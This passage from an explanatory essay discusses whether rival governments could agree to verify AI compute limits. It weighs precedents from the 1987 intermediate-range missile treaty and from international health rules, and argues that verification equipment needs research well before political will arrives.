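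Governments might also doubt that the rules are worth verifying. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that proving a model stayed under a computing limit doesn't prove that it is safe. Better algorithms would also weaken any such limit over time. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will for cooperation, so their review doesn't assess how likely such will is.

The best evidence that states can agree to verification despite deep distrust comes from nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union had at least as much reason to distrust each other as today's AI rivals do, yet they accepted inspections of specific sites under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of verifying missiles had widened what negotiators could realistically agree to, and that the technical work had begun many years earlier. Baker and colleagues add that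 the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of September 11 each led to deep and fairly quick international cooperation. A serious AI accident might also lead to such cooperation.

The comparison has limits, since missiles are much easier to count than copies of a model. International health rules are a less encouraging precedent, because states agreed to report outbreaks but have not done so consistently during major ones. Skeptics are probably right that neither government will open its most secret data centers in the near future. But governments can change their minds within weeks of a disaster, while verification equipment would take at least months to build and probably years to test. If they wait for political will before starting the research, they may have no reliable equipment to install when they want it.
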